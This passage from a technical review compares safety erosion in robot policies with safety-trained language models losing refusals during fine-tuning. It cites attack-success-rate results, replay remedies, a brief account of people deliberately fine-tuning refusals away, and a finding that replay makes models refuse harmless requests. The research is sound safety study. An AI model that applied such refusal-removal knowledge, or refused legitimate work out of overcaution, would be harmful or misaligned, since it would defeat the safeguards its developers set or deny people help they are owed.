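Limiting an update's rank restricts the directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can change. In the two-action example, a rank-1 update can raise the shortcut's probability from 5% to 50% if training makes $B$ or $A$ large enough. The same update affects every state whose inputs give a nonzero $Ax$, including hazardous states that the robot no longer visits.

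Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived a bound on the KL divergence from the original policy for a network with one layer. Leaving out small higher-order terms, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \lesssim \mu\, e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = C\,(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})^2, \qquad C = \eta\sqrt{n}\,G\,t\,(1 + \eta\sqrt{n}\,G)^t,$$

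where $r$ is the rank, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of outputs and inputs, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ limits the gradient and $t$ is the number of updates. The bound does fall with rank, but slowly. For a layer with 256 inputs and outputs, going from rank 8 to rank 1 lowers $\mu$ by 18%. If $\eta\sqrt{n}\,G$ is 0.01, going from 100 updates to 1,000 raises $C$ from 2.7 to about 210,000. Both values make the bound far too large to rule out any real change in behavior.

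In practice, lower rank seems to limit divergence. Rottman and colleagues found that divergence rose with rank when they fine-tuned language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, though the runs were short. They also warn that later layers can amplify a small change in an early one. An engineer using low-rank updates should still measure how far the actions have moved, on stored hazardous states as well as new data. SLowRL's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, which could offset some of the restraint from low rank.

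### What a fallback controller can hide

A filter that catches every dangerous action keeps the robot safe even as the policy beneath it gets worse. Suppose the filter always replaces a dangerous shortcut with a longer, safe route. PPO then credits the proposed shortcut with the reward and consequences of the safe route, so the two choices look equally good. The reward no longer favors or discourages the shortcut, so learning from other situations can make the policy propose it more often without being corrected. If the robot gains some reward before the filter steps in, training will favor starting the shortcut.

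Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that a policy trained this way may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward according to how much the filter had to change the action:

$$r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{applied}} \rVert^2.$$

Suppose an arm proposes a speed of 20 degrees per second near a limit and the filter reduces it to 12. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.64. This gives the policy a cost signal before any violation occurs, which is useful on a machine that can't measure the original cost. The penalty is still soft, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. In tests on a small drone with the filter active, policies trained with the filter flew more smoothly than policies trained without it.

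A policy that proposes unsafe actions may be acceptable if the filter will always be in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter performs at least as well in the long run as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *FAITH* (2026) relies on the filter for safety and leaves safety out of the policy's reward. Its filter is a neural network, so the training software keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe experiences to stop the filter from forgetting them.

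Real filters miss some cases, and erosion makes those misses more frequent. Suppose a recovery controller succeeds 99% of the time. If the prior policy needs it once in 1,000 steps and the adapted policy needs it 20 times, the expected number of falls rises from 0.01 to 0.2 per 1,000 steps. A 1,000-step trial would show no falls about 82% of the time, so the twentyfold increase could easily go unnoticed. Counting takeovers would reveal it at once. Daneshmand and colleagues report no test of the adapted policy with the filter off, so we can't tell from their results whether the policy itself became safer.

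A change in dynamics also affects the recovery controller. A controller trained with varied friction may work on a slippery floor but fail when the robot has a broken leg, so its success rate needs to be measured on the changed robot. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) makes a filter stricter when the forecast change is larger than the changes the learner has recovered from before. This may help if conditions change gradually enough to forecast.

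### Choosing a limit

| | SafeAdapt | SLowRL | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer needs | A complete list of hazardous states and unsafe actions under the old dynamics, and a prior policy that passes the threshold | A safe region for the robot's body and a recovery controller that works on the changed machine | A current policy within budget on the real system, and many recorded episodes |
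| What it guarantees | The most likely action is safe in every listed state, under the old dynamics | Nothing formally | A small chance that any deployed policy exceeds its expected-cost budget on the real system |
| What adaptation it prevents | Any policy outside the box, including safe ones | Changes that need a higher rank, and practice outside the safe region | Switching to a policy that the recorded data can't vouch for |

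SafeAdapt suits a controller that chooses among a few actions in a system small enough to list, especially if the old conditions will return. Its protection is in the weights, so it remains when no filter is running. For a legged robot, the combination in SLowRL is the only one of the three with evidence from hardware, but its protection disappears if someone switches off the recovery controller. SLowRL's objective has no cost term, so an engineer who needs the adapted policy to stay within a budget should add one, or at least penalize takeovers. The engineer should also test the policy in simulation without the filter before relying on it.

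## Fine-tuning safety-trained language models

Language models can lose safe behavior during fine-tuning, much as robot policies do. A model first learns to predict text, some of which explains how to do harm. Its developer then trains it to be safe, usually by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding the safer of two answers. The resulting model helps with ordinary questions but declines harmful requests, such as planning a burglary. Other people often fine-tune it again for a narrower job, such as solving math problems, on data that contain no harmful requests.

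Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, though the increase was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

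### How much refusal is lost

Recent results range from almost no change to a near-total loss of refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on Alpaca and tested them on harmful requests before and after. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of those requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over two seeds. The low-rank runs used LoRA.

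| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | Low-rank, 100 examples | Low-rank, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 updates. It also damaged the models in other ways. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would probably notice the drop and discard the model. The low-rank run with 5,000 examples is more worrying because Llama still scored 65% on MMLU while giving unsafe answers to 45% of harmful requests.

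Extra safety training before fine-tuning didn't reliably help. After training on 256 additional safety examples, Llama gave no unsafe answers, but full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of unsafe answers to 85.7%. With 10,000 additional safety examples, the rate still rose from zero to 59.6%. A perfect test result before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how well refusals will last.

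The effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 after low-rank training on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 1.1. Llama's score also didn't increase after low-rank training on dialogue summaries, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

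Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such results vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose in every case, but the amount varied by seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama's harmful-response rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different results, because it samples its words at random. Chance could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two remedies, but not a rise from 6% to 75%.

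Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names they give belong to the versions without instruction training. If they tested those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer requests at all, rather than from losing a constraint they had learned.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

When the task data contain no harmful requests, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to keep refusing them, as in a state coverage gap. Every example in a dataset such as Alpaca also shows the model answering. If the model starts to answer harmful requests too, its training loss doesn't change, so nothing in training corrects it.

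The loss depends on how much training on the new answers changes the weights, as well as on the lack of rehearsal. Fraser and colleagues kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama had generated itself. Fine-tuning on those answers raised harmfulness far less than fine-tuning on the originals, although the questions included no more harmful requests than before.

Fine-tuning on a task damages a model's refusals if both depend on the same weights. Choosing examples whose gradients conflict less with safety reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, the attack success rate was 53% with one selection method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for random examples.

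Springer and colleagues propose that training can start in a direction that leaves refusals alone and then bend toward the weights that control them. Suppose weight $x$ serves the task, weight $y$ controls refusals, and both start at zero. The task loss is

$$L = -x - c\,xy.$$

At the start, only raising $x$ lowers the loss, so someone who checks the first gradient will find no threat to refusals. Once $x$ has grown, raising $y$ lowers the loss too. If $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, then early in training $x \approx t$ and $y \approx ct^2/2$. If the damage to refusals is $\frac{1}{2}ky^2$, it grows as

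$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,k\,c^2\,t^4,$$

so training twice as long does sixteen times as much damage.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes updates toward safety-related weights. Because calculating this curvature in real models took too much computation, they measured how far the finished update had moved the weights in directions important for safe answers. This measure resembles EWC's penalty with the cross terms included. With full fine-tuning, it separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but with low-rank updates it showed no clear pattern.

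In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured how far the weights moved in a "danger direction", the direction in which training on unsafe answers shifts them. As that movement grew from 0 to 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. This fits the idea of a safety basin, a region of weights where refusals hold and outside which they fail quickly. A short trial run could therefore look harmless, as in the two-action example.

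It is less clear that the model moved specifically toward danger. Wang and colleagues derived the danger direction from supervised fine-tuning, which they also used on Dolly, but derived an opposing safety direction from another training method. Part of the measured movement may therefore occur with any supervised fine-tuning.

A model that has stopped refusing may still have most of what it learned in safety training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, then brought the attack success rate back to zero with 10 safety examples. When they fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama model with the most safety training, starting each answer with a short apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. They conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads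 to a refusal.

The quick recovery supports that conclusion. Another of their tests provides weaker evidence. They copied the internal state after the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. But that state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have this effect wherever in the network the damage was.

### Replaying safety examples

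If refusals are so easy to restore, including a few safety examples in fine-tuning might prevent their loss. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this loss as catastrophic forgetting and compare remedies from continual learning. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, which had no safety training, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and the rest harmless requests that looked suspicious.

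They then fine-tuned the model with low-rank updates on GSM8K, SST2 (movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative) or Python code. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the task score, both in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
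| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Model merging (MagMax) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

DER, refresh learning and A-GEM all reuse stored safety examples, 250 for math and sentiment and 500 for code. DER stores harmful requests $x$ with the safety-trained model's raw output scores $z$, and adds a penalty to the task loss:

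$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's scores. This works much like a KL penalty on stored hazardous states. A-GEM computes a gradient on the stored examples and, if the task gradient opposes it, removes the opposing part, as PCRPO does with reward and cost. Refresh learning mixes stored examples into the training data and adds a small unlearning step before each update, to avoid memorizing old examples too closely.

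All three methods kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task, and they usually reduced task performance only slightly. The model trained with DER solved 14 fewer of the 500 math problems and three fewer of the 164 code problems than the model trained with plain fine-tuning, but these differences could be due to chance. Refresh learning lowered performance on sentiment by 8 percentage points, which is less likely to be chance.

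With EWC, the model learned the math task but answered 45% of harmful requests. On code, it refused most harmful requests but solved fewer than half as many problems as after plain fine-tuning. There is only one EWC result per task, so another penalty strength might have done better. Still, a penalty that is too weak on one task and too strong on another is hard to set in advance.

EWC's low importance estimates for confident behavior probably contributed. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the largest Fisher values for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. They interpret this as a sign of a flatter, more stable geometry, but greater confidence would produce the same reduction. They also found that Fisher values rose in the last layers after fine-tuning, which could be a result of lost confidence rather than its cause.

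Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples and instead penalizes changes in the model's internal state on the task data. It still kept the attack success rate below 5%, which is surprising because the penalty does not directly protect behavior in situations that no longer occur in training. This may be because keeping the internal state stable on math problems also limits changes to the weights behind refusals.

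Replay can make a model too cautious. When Alssum and colleagues added harmful examples to the task data, models fine-tuned with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning and 1% to 3% with LwF. The stored examples contain only refusals, so adding harmless requests with helpful answers might reduce the problem. The comparison omits the safety-trained model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved existing caution instead of adding to it.

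In these experiments, the same team did both the safety training and the fine-tuning, so it could replay the original safety examples. Someone adapting another company's model usually doesn't have those examples. A small substitute set may be enough, since refusals in Guo and colleagues' models returned after a small number of examples. When the task data included harmful examples, DER had an attack success rate of 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250.

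The developer can also change the original safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) modifies it so that later changes to the model reduce the safety reward less. Mistral and Qwen models trained this way initially did about as well as conventionally trained ones. During fine-tuning on Alpaca, they kept more of their safety reward than the conventional models at the same KL divergence from their starting points.

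### Deliberate removal of refusals

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, which can take relatively little harmful training data. Harmful examples can also enter a company's dataset unnoticed. In both cases, the training examples directly teach the model to answer harmful requests. This is closer to rewarding a robot for taking a dangerous shortcut than to letting its learned avoidance of the shortcut fade.

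When a tenth of the task data was harmful in Alssum and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate after plain fine-tuning was between 77% and 87%. DER kept the rate below 6%. With A-GEM, which had done about as well as DER on harmless data, it rose to between 7% and 17%. LwF's rates on all three tasks were exactly the same as with harmless data, so one set of figures may be a copying error. When a fifth of the math data was harmful, LwF's rate rose to 56%.

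A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the data, replay safety examples and test the result before releasing it. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became less harmful, which suggests that OpenAI had added its own safeguards. A company cannot enforce these measures once people can download a model's weights and train it themselves.

### Training on verifiable rewards

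Most of these studies used supervised fine-tuning on given answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates. The earlier comparison in *RL's Razor* suggests that training a model on its own answers keeps it closer to its starting point, and Fraser and colleagues' result with self-generated answers suggests that such training may also preserve refusals.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. In this method, software checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The objective also includes a KL penalty with weight $\beta$.

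They treat an answer as following one of a finite number of paths $r$. For a request $x$, each path has a fixed probability $g_x(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. As in the earlier KL analysis, the best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each path's probability under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $w = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting change in the probability of a safe answer is

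$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

Cho, Song and colleagues give the absolute value of the right-hand side as an upper bound, but the equation holds exactly. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This condition holds for harmful requests if the reward is always zero outside the task. Without independence, safety changes by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance between two distributions.

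Suppose a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, and a badly designed reward gives 1 for any answer and 0 for a refusal. With $\beta = 1$, the rate rises to 12.5%, while the bound allows a change of up to 34 percentage points. Cho, Song and colleagues trained their models with a $\beta$ of 0.001 or less. At that strength, the model would answer almost every time, and the bound would be 440 percentage points, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 100. A KL penalty this weak therefore doesn't protect refusals if the reward favors unsafe answers.

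The independence condition also leaves out the main danger of fine-tuning on harmless data. The theory derives the best policy for each request separately, which assumes that training on a math problem doesn't affect answers to other requests. In a real network, that training changes weights the model also uses to refuse harmful requests. Giving every answer to a harmful request a reward of zero doesn't prevent this.

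The experiments therefore matter more than the bound. Cho, Song and colleagues tested models on five sets of unsafe instructions, 1,418 in total. On average, the rate of harmful answers was 3.2 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning and 24.8 points higher after supervised fine-tuning. Weighting their published results by the number of instructions in each set gives a rate for each model:

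| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, math | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, math (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
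| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, math (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average decrease comes entirely from the math models, which initially gave harmful answers to most of the requests and had little safe behavior to lose. In the three runs that started from an Instruct model, the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 4 percentage points. On the largest test set, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is more than sampling error would explain for 1,000 requests.

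These results suggest that training on verifiable rewards damages safety less than the supervised runs did. The comparison is uncertain because other groups trained the two supervised models on different data, which may explain part of the gap. The results don't show that training on verifiable rewards improves the safety of a model that already refuses reliably.

Cho, Song and colleagues also cite reports of weaker safety after reinforcement learning, or after a mixture of reinforcement and supervised learning. These include a Cisco security analysis of DeepSeek and other reasoning models by Kassianik and Karbasi, and work by Huang and colleagues on the trade-off between safety and reasoning. If a model went through both kinds of training, testing the finished model can't show which one weakened its safety.

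No direct replication from 2026 appears to be available. Some related work keeps a safety reward in the objective. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with such a reward improved safety more consistently than supervised safety training and preserved reasoning better. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach safety, but it doesn't show that safety is preserved when the reward covers only a task.

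Even a safety reward can fail to affect training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) examines group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is unsafe, all score zero and none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that request. If a model answers a request safely 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will be entirely unsafe about 66% of the time. In experiments with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, unsafe responses to difficult requests remained common and became more varied during training.

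### How far the comparison with constrained policies goes

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The main elements of the constrained problem carry over to language models as follows.

| Constrained policy | Language model |
|---|---|
| Prior policy | Safety-trained model before further fine-tuning |
| Hazardous state | Harmful request |
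| Safe action | Refusal or a safe alternative answer |
| Cost signal | Refusal examples, safety preferences or a safety reward |
| Reward-only fine-tuning | Training on task data or task reward with no safety signal |
| Retention loss | Rise in the attack success rate on the same harmful requests |
| Rehearsal of hazardous states | Replay of safety examples |

Fine-tuning a safety-trained language model is most like adapting a robot when the robot has stopped visiting certain hazards. Those hazards are missing from its new data, just as harmful requests are missing from task data. Replay has worked in language models, which is a reason to try storing hazardous states the robot visited before adaptation and replaying them during it.

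Replay is easier for language models than for robots, however, because a stored safety example includes the right answer, while a stored collision includes only the robot's action and its result. The robot still has to work out a better action, which may be why sampling catastrophes more often didn't help Lipton and colleagues' agents.

Fine-tuning a language model changes the mix of requests but usually not the consequences of an answer. A refusal that was right before fine-tuning is still right afterward. Holding the model to its old answers on harmful requests is therefore safe, whereas holding a robot to its old actions after friction changes may cause a collision. If the test requests and instructions stay the same, there is also no transfer gap, so comparing the model before and after fine-tuning directly measures the effect of training.

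The incentives also differ, because a robot rewarded for speed gains by breaking a speed limit, while a model trained to solve math problems gains nothing by answering a request for help with a crime. The loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning is therefore evidence of interference, but it is little guide to what happens when reward favors the violation, as it did for the KUKA arm. Most of this evidence also comes from supervised fine-tuning, which limits the comparison further, because training on a fixed set of answers can change a model more than training on its own attempts would.

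Language-model developers usually have no explicit cost or budget. Safety training teaches by example that certain answers are wrong, but sets no limit on how often they may occur. An attack success rate of 2% can be compared with another model's rate, but it can't show whether a model has met its constraint until someone decides how many unsafe answers are acceptable and for which kinds of request. The rate also doesn't measure expected cost in normal use, because every test request is harmful and most real ones aren't.

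Researchers usually rely on another model to judge whether an answer is unsafe, which is less exact than counting collisions in a simulator. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used had agreed with human labels in an earlier evaluation with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It judged only whether the model had fulfilled a request, not how much harm the answer could do. When asked for insults, one fine-tuned model made a harmless remark about the economy and another produced a stream of abuse, and the judge counted both as failures.

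Tests can also miss the situations in which a model's behavior has changed. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, on a narrow set of harmful examples. With their smallest low-rank update, the model's misalignment score on unrelated text questions was 1.2 out of 100, about the same as before fine-tuning, but its score on unrelated questions with images was 39.
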